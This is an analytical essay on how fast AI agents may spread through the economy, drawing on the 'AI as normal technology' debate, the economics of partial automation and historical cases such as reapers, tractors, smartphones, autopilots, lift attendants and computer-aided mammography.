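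In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads especially slowly where mistakes are costly. In earlier work they had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals would do, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways their developers do not foresee. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on doctors who had already spotted the illness. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce caution in such settings.

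In other cases, adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations can change. Much of what a firm knows is in its employees' heads, so developers have to learn it by working inside the firm, one industry and sometimes one company at a time. In Second Thoughts, Newman calls this dependence on lessons from real use the mark of a "normal" technology. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took some twenty years of careful road trials.

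Their last premise is that automation changes what counts as valuable work. When machines make a task cheap, people move on to tasks that machines cannot yet do, so most of the economy does not become automatic all at once. Because of these premises, and because electricity, computers and the internet took decades, they conclude that AI will too. Matthew Barnett had made a similar case in 2021 in *Three Reasons to Expect Long AI Timelines*, citing regulation, the delay between inventing and deploying technologies, and a tendency to overestimate how general AI systems are.

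The premise about serious mistakes rests mainly on evidence from tools that predate chatbots. Those tools each did only one thing, and a hospital had to buy and install them. Critics dispute how well the premise applies to general-purpose AI.

### Does AI need the same preparation?

The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that general-purpose AI avoids most of the preparation that specialized tools require. To adopt a sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire technicians and train its doctors. Doctors who want ChatGPT's opinion need only the computer or phone they already have. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. It argues that because such AI is general and in some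 ways resembles a person, it fits into existing work as a paralegal fits into a law office.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that having access to a tool is not the same as using it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. They concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. The 76% and the 12% come from different surveys that asked different questions, so neither refutes the other. In both surveys, doctors remain responsible for the patient. An autonomous system that treated patients would have to satisfy medical regulators and malpractice law, which a chatbot on a doctor's phone can bypass.

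A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, compares AI with search engines and smartphones, which spread in years, and argues that slow adoption reveals more about institutions than about the technology. But that argument supports using slow adoption of assistants to predict slow adoption of agents, because if hospitals and courts adopt everything slowly, they will adopt agents slowly too. The reply also accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right than wrong about how recognisable the labour market will be in 2035.

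### Who sets the pace

The AI Futures Project also argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how quickly AI starts to matter, so adoption at the average hospital is a poor guide. Its forecasters care most about adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies know the technology well and face little regulation, so the usual barriers hardly apply to them.

Economists argue that new firms offer one route to leapfrogging, because they can design their work around agents from the start and have no old routines to rebuild. Electrification partly supports this, since new factories were the first to adopt the new layouts. Independent telephone companies show the argument's limits, although they faced a protected monopoly, which was unusually hard to displace. New firms are also subject to rules and liability, so a new insurer with no clerks would still need a licence.

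In a 2025 conversation with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, said that the most conservative users decide when the last job changes, but the first drastic effects will appear wherever adoption is easiest. Narayanan replied that the effect on everyone outside AI companies will be gradual, whatever happens inside them. For forecasters, the average use of assistants across the economy may help predict when most workers will feel the effects of agents, but it provides almost no information about AI research done by AI.

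### Can a capable system do its own integration?

Patel's claim that firms could take on capable AI as readily as they hire people depends on AI doing much of the work of integrating itself. The case that it can is strongest for building products. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the software around a social media recommendation system can run to a million lines, much of it written by hand. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that programmers at some companies now write very little code themselves, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 90% of its own code. The AI Futures Project also expects superintelligent AI to help cut through bureaucracy.

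Cotra described how developers might train an AI on games, simulations and work inside their own companies until it could learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples, as people do. If that worked, she said, its flexibility would surprise people who based their expectations on earlier systems such as ChatGPT. Even accurate data on the use of assistants would then be a poor predictor of how quickly autonomous AI spreads.

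Narayanan thought that AI systems would often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks in real organisations. He gave examples of evidence that would change his mind. One was a general personal assistant that, within a year or two, could reliably book flights and send emails without special set-up. Another was a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that developers had taught an AI mostly in the laboratory. A third was heavy reliance on AI for broad decisions inside AI companies.

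In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor remain "extremely skeptical" that agents could be "drop-in replacements" for workers and spare firms the work of evaluating them and fitting them into workflows. They add in their guide that the steps AI speeds up are seldom bottlenecks, because earlier software has already made those steps quick. The remaining bottlenecks often come from regulation or other outside constraints. For example, American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not upgrading it are obvious.

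Reliability is the part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that technical progress could most easily weaken. Early in 2026, they and several colleagues proposed that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability was lagging behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). In May, writing with three colleagues in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they examined Google's statement that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. But they accepted that agents can now work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help.

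That concession weakens only one of the barriers. An insurer can more easily trust an agent with claims once the agent stops making careless mistakes, but its managers must still reorganise the office and its regulator must still allow the change. In the same month, Kapoor and Narayanan repeated that rapid, widespread job losses were unlikely, because firms still had to build products, change workflows and deal with regulation before a new capability affected the economy.

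## Performance and cost thresholds

In the threshold model, a product that gets a little better or cheaper every year gains a few more users every year. User counts alone make this look like slow acceptance of a single product, although the version sold at the end of the period may do far more than the one sold at the start. Economic historians have argued for decades over whether the threshold model explains the slow spread of the reaper and the tractor.

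### Reapers

Obed Hussey patented a mechanical reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented a rival in 1834, but farmers did not buy many until the mid-1850s. According to *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016), Hussey was making up to ten a year by the end of the 1830s, while the McCormick family sold one machine in that decade and had to take it back. The McCormicks sold two in 1840, 29 in 1843 and more than 5,000 in 1859.

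In his 1966 study of the Midwest, David put numbers on the farm size below which a reaper was a bad purchase. In simplified form,

break-even acreage = yearly cost of the reaper ÷ wages saved per acre

A $125 reaper that lasts ten years would cost about $16 a year in wear and interest. If it saves 35 cents in wages per acre, it pays for itself on farms with at least 46 acres of grain. If wages rise by a third, the break-even point falls to 35 acres.

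David's own results were close to these. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah* reports that he put the threshold at about 46 acres at the start of the 1850s, 21 acres more than the average farm had in wheat. Over the next four years the gap shrank to 5 acres, because railway building raised wages relative to the price of a reaper and farms were growing. David assumed that most farms were close to the average size, so as the gap shrank, a reaper became worth buying for a large number of farms.

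Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, objected that a farmer did not need to buy a whole reaper to use one. In a sample from McCormick's sales ledgers, joint buyers bought 24% of the reapers sold in 1854 and 23% of those sold in 1859. Other farmers hired a reaper. An 1849 advertisement claimed that many owners had earned back the price in a single year by harvesting for their neighbours. Advertisements are weak evidence, but farmers' diaries also mention sharing.

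This is a serious problem for David's version of the threshold. By his figures, two neighbours with 25 acres each had enough land between them to justify a reaper at the start of the 1850s, before sales took off. Their grain ripened at about the same time, which limited how many farms one machine could serve, but two farms were enough to reach the threshold.

In a later exchange, Olmstead (1979) defended a second criticism in *The Diffusion of the Reaper*. When he replaced two of David's assumptions with values he thought fitted the evidence better, the threshold rose by about 93%. (He had first reported that it more than doubled, but accepted the correction.) In the example above, a reaper that lasts five years instead of ten, bought with credit at 10% instead of 6%, costs $31 a year and needs 89 acres, so an average farm would have had to share it with two or three others.

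Olmstead also faulted David for treating the reaper of the 1830s as a finished product. Farmers complained that Hussey's machine left the stubble too long and clogged in damp grain, and McCormick later admitted that the two reapers he sold in 1840 were not very useful. By 1864 two thirds of the reapers McCormick made could rake the cut grain off the platform, a job that had needed a second worker. Rhodes traces the belief that the reaper was complete from the start partly to the McCormick company, which spent decades advertising the 1831 model as the whole invention.

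If farmers could share machines, farm size mattered less than David thought, and the machine's quality and cost per acre mattered more. Quality and cost can also cross a threshold, but they cross it for a whole district at about the same time, so farm size no longer explains why one farmer bought years before another.

### Tractors

Price alone did not seem to explain why farmers were slow to buy tractors. After adjusting for inflation, a mid-size tractor cost about as much in the 1940s and 1950s as in the 1920s, yet most farmers bought one only in the later period. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but had not.

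In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri asked whether the delay in adopting tractors could be explained without any obstacles to adoption. Their model leaves out the usual obstacles. Farmers know all about tractors, gain nothing by watching their neighbours, and can rent any machine for as long as they need it, so no farm is too small to use one. Each year they choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, workers and land.

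They first estimated tractor quality from the prices, sales and features of almost every model made from 1919 to 1955. Their index of quality more than doubled over that period, and the price per unit of quality fell by about a third. They then estimated how readily farmers substituted one input for another, and found that tractors and horses were close substitutes. Farmers could replace labour with tractors more easily than with horses, so a rise in wages hurt horse farming more. Finally, they set the remaining parameters to match the numbers of horses and tractors, relative to farm output, in 1910 and 1960, and used actual wages, prices and interest rates for the years between.

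The model's predicted number of tractors closely followed the real S-curve. The model also did reasonably well on farm employment and land prices, which it was not designed to reproduce, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.67. It did worse on horses, whose numbers fell less steeply after 1940 than it predicted.

Manuelli and Seshadri then held one factor at a time at its 1910 level. With farm wages fixed, the model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. Actual wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half in the early 1930s and doubled in the 1940s. With tractor quality fixed, the model predicts far too few tractors in every decade, especially after 1940. On this account, treating a 1910 tractor and a 1960 tractor as the same product leads to the mistaken conclusion that farmers were slow to adopt them.

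The study shows that a model without obstacles can explain farmers' choices, but this doesn't rule obstacles out. It adjusts farm productivity each year so that the model matches actual output, and it averages prices over five years, in part to account for the costs of switching. It also takes the improvement in tractors as given, so if something slowed the engineers, the model would treat the slower improvement as ordinary progress.

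*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes how tractors improved. The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough, but they could not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 could, and it also powered the equipment it towed. General-purpose tractors like it rose from 38% of sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940, while the standard type fell from 92% in 1925 to 4%. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, were on 95% of new tractors within six years. An engineer who was an early buyer recalled that before air filters improved, his machines needed valve repairs within a year.

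Tractor buyers switched from the older design to a better one in about 15 years, but only 23% of farms had a tractor of any kind in 1940. The quick switch among buyers did not mean that most farms adopted tractors.

How slow the tractor was also depends on what one counts, as the census data that Olmstead and Rhode compiled show.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
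|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 11% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 65% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 88% |

Large farms bought tractors first, so tractors supplied most of the power while most farms still had none. AI assistants show the reverse pattern, since many firms use them but for only a small part of their work.

The two historians doubt that farmers faced a single break-even farm size. Most were choosing among tractors of several sizes for some jobs and teams of horses for others, and in 1940 about four fifths of the farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules. Farm size was also partly a result of adoption. In North and South Dakota, 44% of tractor buyers later enlarged their farms, by an average of 139 acres. A survey of farm sizes taken before the tractor arrived would therefore have underestimated how many farms it would eventually suit.

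### From organisers to smartphones

Handheld organisers did part of what a smartphone does. The best known, the Palm Pilot, went on sale in 1996 for about $300. It held a calendar, an address book and notes, which the owner copied to and from a desktop computer. Manufacturers shipped about 12 million organisers worldwide in 2002, by which time sales had stopped growing.

Apple released the iPhone in June 2007. The market research firm Gartner counted about 122 million smartphones sold that year, most of them simpler than the iPhone, and 968 million sold in 2013. In Pew Research Center surveys, 35% of American adults had a smartphone in 2011 and 77% in late 2016.

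A low price does not explain how this started, because the first iPhone cost at least $499 with a two-year phone contract, far more than an organiser. It was much better than an organiser, but it used a slow mobile network and could not run other companies' apps. In July 2008 Apple released a model for the faster 3G networks, opened its App Store, and cut the shop price to $199, with phone companies recovering the rest through monthly bills. Apple sold 0.7 million iPhones in the quarter before, when the old model was running out, and 6.9 million in the quarter after. Quality, price and infrastructure all changed within two days, so these figures do not show how much each contributed.

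Much of the infrastructure for smartphones came from ordinary mobile phones, for which phone companies had already built networks and signed up customers. People bought more than a billion of those phones in 2007. A forecaster who looked only at the smartphone's other precursor, the electronic organiser, would have greatly underestimated smartphone adoption. Coding agents are in a similar position, since they rely on online code repositories and automated tests that programmers set up long before AI assistants existed.

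A single case chosen because the successor did well cannot show how often weak products have successful successors. Many weak products have had weak successors, and few people remember them.

### Reliability over many steps

Reliability is one likely threshold for agents. An assistant that makes a mistake in one suggestion out of twenty is still useful, because the user rejects that suggestion and carries on. An agent that works through twenty steps alone has to get all of them right. If each step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and any error ruins the task, the agent completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ.

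| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate per step from 5% to 1% more than doubles the share of 20-step tasks that an agent completes. It raises the share of 100-step tasks completed about sixtyfold, although the agent still fails most of them.

The firm also has to spend employee time checking the agent's work. Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes, checking the agent's version takes 25 minutes, and the employee redoes every failed task from the beginning. If the agent completes a share q of tasks correctly, the firm saves an average of 60q − 25 minutes per task. With a 95% success rate per step, it loses between three and four minutes on each 20-step task. With 99% it saves 24 minutes, and with 99.9% it saves 34. A sensible firm would reject the 95% agent and buy the 99% agent, though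 their success rates differ by only four percentage points per step.

Leaving the agent unchecked has a further threshold. Skipping the check saves 25 minutes but lets failures through. At 99% reliability per step, skipping it makes sense only if the loss from an unnoticed failure is worth less than about three hours of work. At 99.9%, the limit is about 22 hours. The same agent may therefore reach this threshold for sorting post years before it does for paying large claims.

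Errors in real tasks are rarely independent, which can raise or lower an agent's success rate. An agent that tests its own work can fix some of its mistakes. If an agent with 95% success per step fixes four out of five mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises to 99%, and it completes 82% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%.

Errors also cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99.9% of steps in four fifths of its tasks and on only 75% of steps in the rest. It still averages about 95% per step, but it completes 78% of the tasks. If the firm can tell in advance which tasks are difficult, it can give the agent only the easier ones and skip most of the checking. Otherwise the firm has to check everything.

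Clustering of errors weakens the common safeguard of having a second copy of the model review the first copy's work. If two reviewers each miss 2% of errors independently, both will miss only 0.04%. But two copies of one model may miss nearly the same 2%.

### Patel's case against blaming diffusion

Patel attributes the limited use of AI to its not yet having reached the threshold of matching a human worker. In his December 2025 post, he called the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He argued that AI that did match a human worker would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read a company's messages and files within minutes and take over skills that other copies had learned. He also argued that hiring is risky because employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad, whereas a firm that has tested one copy of an AI knows what the next will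 be like.

He supported this by comparing wages with AI revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in total, so firms should be willing to pay trillions for an AI equivalent. He put AI companies' revenue at about one ten-thousandth of that.

Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner where a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because every laboratory prepares slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks. He argues that people are valuable because they can learn these tasks without anyone building a training programme for each one.

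Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered him in an interview in early 2026. He agreed that nobody yet had AI at the level Patel described, but said that delay in adoption was also real. His example was Claude Code, which any developer can set up easily but which large companies adopt many months later than start-ups do. At large companies, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and managers have to justify the cost and organise access for thousands of programmers.

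This is a good reply because both groups can buy the same product on the same day, so a difference in the model's abilities cannot explain the gap. The comparison is imperfect, since the tool may work better on a start-up's small, new program than on a bank's old one. Amodei also sells the product, which gives him a reason to think that customers, not the product, limit adoption. Still, the delay he describes is a matter of months.

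Amodei did not expect long delays by historical standards. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, reports his figures for Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing about tenfold a year and reached $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. That suggests Patel's gap was closer to three orders of magnitude than four. Amodei guessed that even far more powerful AI might bring growth of three to ten times a year. At those rates, revenue would take between three and a little over six years to rise from $10 billion to $10 trillion. That lag would matter a great deal to a government or an investor, but it is far shorter than the forty years of electrification. After hearing the argument, Patel accepted that there might be a slight slowdown.

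Patel's inference from revenue also has a weakness. When sellers compete, customers can pay far less than they gain, and Patel expects competition among AI companies to remain fierce. Despite low revenue, models in 2025 could therefore have been more useful than their price suggested, although it is hard to believe they were a thousand times more useful.

The comparison with hiring also leaves out some of the delays in adopting autonomous AI. Firms can hire people easily because contracts, professional licences, references and the courts are already set up for people. Even a skilled immigrant may be held up by these institutions, such as a surgeon who has to requalify before operating in a new country. A new employee also usually fills a gap in an existing team, whose routines stay the same. A firm that replaced a whole department with agents would have to redesign the work, which takes longer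 than filling one vacancy. These delays would apply even to an AI that passed every test of ability.

A model's usefulness also depends on the product around it. Programmers get much less from a model through a chat window than from the same model inside a tool that can open files and run tests. Until accountants have an equivalent tool, their low use of AI will be partly due to its absence, not just to the model's limited intelligence or their own caution.

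Amodei and Patel disagreed most clearly about learning on the job. Amodei said that a coding agent can read a company's code at the start of a task and pick up in minutes what a new engineer learns in months, and that customers seldom complain about its lack of experience with them. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of what the workers know, and few other jobs leave such a record. If he is right, success in programming will not carry over to most other jobs until models can learn from experience as people do, which he expects to take another five to ten years. On that view, most of the delay comes before the technology is good enough, so low use of assistants in the meantime is weak evidence of how quickly firms will adopt later systems.

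## Keeping the human operator or removing them

When an AI system becomes reliable enough to do a task alone, the firm that owns it still has to decide whether to keep a human operator. Removing the operator changes both the benefits and the costs abruptly, though it may look like the last small improvement to an assistant. While an operator has to stay, the firm pays their wages, and the work stops when they go home. Without that requirement, one employee can oversee many copies of the system at any hour, but the firm loses the person who caught the system's mistakes, answered for them and held the licence to do the work.

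### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose a tool covers a share a of the work in a job and does that share k times as fast as a person. A job that took one hour now takes 1 − a hours for the work the tool does not cover and a/k hours for the work it does. Output per hour therefore grows by a factor of

gain = 1/(1 − a + a/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors could speed up a program only so far.

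| Share covered | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 | no limit |

A tool that does 30% of a person's work at twice the speed raises their output by 18%. Even an infinitely fast tool would raise it by only 43%, because the person still has to do the other 70%. A tool that does 95% of the work at ten times the speed multiplies output by 6.9. Extra coverage also adds more when the tool already covers most of the work. At unlimited speed, going from 30% to 35% coverage raises output from 1.43 to 1.54 times its original level, whereas going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 to 20 times. A firm that sensibly declined to reorganise its office for an 18% gain might therefore hurry to do so for a 590% gain.

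The share a includes only work that the person no longer has to attend to. A lane-keeping system may steer for 95% of a motorway journey, but if the driver has to watch the road throughout, it saves no time and a is zero. If the car needs no driver and one remote employee can help 20 cars, each employee supports 20 times as many journeys as a driver would. Waiting for people also limits how much an agent can do. An agent that needs a manager's approval every hour works about 40 hours a week rather than the full 168.

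### The last few tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. A hospital that can take ten times as many scans, for example, does not need fewer surgeons. Economists call this a weak-link model, because the scarcest task limits total output. As machines make some tasks cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on the rest. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In one scenario, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two thirds of national income even when almost no tasks are left to them.

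Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the limit. They ask what happens if machines become infinitely good at some set of tasks and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of spending that goes to those tasks, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, people need everything in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one thing makes up for any shortage of the others. Setting σ = 0.5 gives the earlier formula with unlimited speed.

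| Tasks done infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid labour (33%) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, partly because the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. The choice of σ matters a great deal, as the bottom row shows. They also find that if people keep 5% of tasks for ever, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, such as looking after a confused patient through the night. If machines take over every task, growth accelerates without limit. This does not happen until about 2060, even if machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry.

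The Bayesian Investor blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes that timetable. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take bottlenecks from tasks that resist automation. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all useful work if it has enough computing power. It concludes that machines will eventually do all the work that growth depends on, and that output will then grow as fast as computing power does. People will still have some work that growth does not depend on, perhaps in crafts or hospitality. So the tasks that resist automation hold growth back only while at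 least one of them is essential to it.

The last tasks may also take a long time to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that improve as firms collect data, and finds that the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law, even when it eventually reaches zero. For example, if the share halves each time the elapsed time doubles, a share of 10% after ten years is still 2.5% after forty.

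Inside a single firm, the last task can be harder to automate than the first for a different reason. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole output. Suppose a worker splits the day equally among four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. Set each quality at 1, so output is also 1. If a machine takes over one task at quality 1, the worker has time to do the other three a third better, and output rises to 1.33³, or about 2.4. If it takes over three at that quality, the worker spends all day on the last one and does it four times as well.

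In this example, a machine was worth using on the first task if its quality was above 0.42. To replace the worker on the last task without loss, it needs a quality of 4, almost ten times as high. A firm may accept a worse product to save a wage, which would lower the threshold. But workers can become more valuable as machines take over the tasks around them, and Gans and Goldfarb find that wages can rise.

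Another model explains why the move to autonomy may come suddenly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person has to check any step AI does on its own, but only the last of several consecutive AI steps. Suppose a step takes a person 20 minutes, checking takes 15, and the AI tries again whenever the check fails. If the AI gets each step right 70% of the time, a single AI step takes about 21 minutes of checking on average, so the person should do it. Two AI steps in a row take about 31 minutes of checking, compared with 40 minutes for a person to do them, so the AI should do both. Below about 61% reliability, the person should do both. Gradual improvement therefore changes nothing for a while, and then several steps move to the AI at once.

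Demirer and colleagues tested this with data on which work tasks people already hand to AI. Those tasks sit next to one another more often than chance would produce, and the same kind of step is more likely to go to AI when its neighbours do. The evidence fits the theory but doesn't prove it. A language model produced much of the task ordering, though the results held up in business processes that practitioners had documented. If the theory is right, counting the separate steps that assistants do will be little help in predicting when an agent takes over the whole sequence.

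There is also a good argument that firms will stop short of full autonomy indefinitely. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, point out that accuracy gets more expensive as it approaches perfection. If every halving of the error rate doubles the cost, cutting errors from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the cost by 100. A firm that would save little labour from that last improvement will keep people for the difficult cases. They applied their model to 420 visual tasks and estimated that individual firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for those tasks, mostly by automating part of a task.

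When one supplier develops a system for every firm that does the same task, it can spread the cost of the last improvement over all of them. Li and colleagues find that many more tasks then become worth automating, and that firms typically automate most of each one. An office with ten clerks might reasonably keep them all until a supplier sells the same autonomous system to ten thousand offices.

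### What else leaves with the operator

These models mostly count time and quality. An owner deciding whether to remove an operator faces a broader comparison:

wages saved > extra losses from failures + cost of permission, insurance and new equipment

The terms on the right are small for an assistant because its user catches its errors and remains responsible for the work. Without that user, the rules on liability and approval become stricter, as they would for the insurer's claims agent. Workers who welcomed the assistant may also resist being replaced, and the firm may face organisational problems like those AT&T had when it replaced telephone operators.

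### Pilots

Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot in 1914, and airlines were using autopilots by the 1930s. Automation reduced cockpit crews. A long-distance airliner of the late 1940s might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, while the long-haul jets of the 1980s needed only two pilots. The reductions stopped there, although an Airbus A350 has since taxied, taken off and landed by itself, according to the magazine FLYER, while two pilots held their hands over the controls.

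Aircraft makers have proposed going further on long flights by letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. European rules require two pilots on any commercial jet. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed the idea for the European regulator using interviews, a large survey and experiments in two flight simulators. The solo periods would last two to two and a half hours, whereas a pilot today may nap in the cockpit for at most 45 minutes. When a solo period ended unexpectedly, crews found it hard to work as a team again. The experiments did not show that grogginess after waking harmed their flying, but earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes.

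The regulator, EASA, concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that smaller crews would be as safe as two pilots in current cockpits. The unsolved problems it listed included fatigue, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and detecting when a lone pilot has collapsed. It now plans to add better automation to two-pilot cockpits, and to consider smaller crews only after that technology has been proven there.

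A rough calculation shows how strict the standard of equal safety is. Suppose the second pilot costs $300 per flight hour and a crash costs $2 billion, mostly in lives. Removing the pilot would save money overall if it caused less than one extra crash per 6.7 million flight hours, or about one in three million two-hour flights. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in roughly 40 million flights in 2024, about one in six million. Airlines could therefore more than double their rate of fatal accidents and still save more than the extra crashes cost. Regulators and passengers would not accept that, so the wage saving of a couple of dollars per passenger per hour has little influence.

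Unions oppose smaller crews as well. The International Transport Workers' Federation, in its campaign *Safety Starts With 2*, calls them "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and a first step towards removing staff across aviation. Cabin crew, ground staff, air traffic controllers and engineers have joined the pilots in opposing the change, according to the federation's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

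Regulators can also withdraw permission to fly with fewer pilots. For 40 years, an exemption let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, and about 1,250 aircraft were eligible (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew the exemption in September 2026, citing safety concerns and widespread failure to follow its conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later, the head of the agency supported looking for another way to allow such flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

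Almost every airliner has an autopilot, and pilots use it for most of a typical flight. Neither the high adoption rate nor the heavy use has helped to predict when airlines would remove the pilots.

### Lift attendants

Lifts followed the opposite course. By about 1900 Otis, the largest American lift maker, was selling push-button lifts that passengers could work themselves, mainly for houses and small apartment buildings. Large buildings kept attendants for another half century. From 1924 Otis also sold a system that drove the car and stopped it level with the floor, so that the attendant only pressed buttons and worked the doors. This system was a precursor tool that did most of the attendant's job without replacing the attendant.

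Buildings kept lift attendants partly because early push-button lifts could not decide well which car should answer which call in a tall building with a dozen lifts. Passengers were also uneasy about riding in a lift with nobody in charge. In September 1945 some 15,000 New York lift attendants, doormen and other building workers went on strike, which kept office workers across the city from reaching their desks and gave owners a reason to want lifts that ran without staff. In 1950 Otis installed its first lifts of that kind for a large office building, in Dallas, and over the next two decades attendants largely disappeared. James Bessen, in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), found that of about 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, automation had eliminated only one, the lift operator.

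Lift attendants have mostly disappeared, but a forecaster in 1945 might have thought them permanent because self-service lifts had already been on sale for over forty years. The same reasoning about autopilots would have correctly predicted that airliners would keep their pilots for at least the next eighty years. One difference is that a lift can stop when it fails, hold its doors shut and wait for an engineer, while an aircraft has to keep flying until somebody lands it. Wages also mattered more for lifts, because each one needed its own attendant all day, while an airline spreads a pilot's pay over more than a hundred passengers.

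Labour opposition has helped to keep pilots in the cockpit, but the attendants' strike made it more attractive to replace them. An employer has more to gain from replacing a small group of workers with a machine if those workers can shut down the business, provided the law allows the machine.

### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, marks suspicious spots on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) for the radiologist to look at again. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon began paying extra for it. By 2008 radiologists used CAD for about three quarters of Medicare screening mammograms, which is fast for medicine.

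Computer-aided detection did not bring the expected benefits. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) compared facilities before and after they adopted it. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear increase in cancers found. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) examined about 626,000 mammograms. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand with or without the software.

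CAD left the radiologist's work as it was, so a was zero in the formula, and the marks it added for the radiologist to dismiss made the job slightly longer. Clinics bought it because an insurer paid for it, so its rapid spread was not evidence that it was useful or that software was about to replace radiologists.

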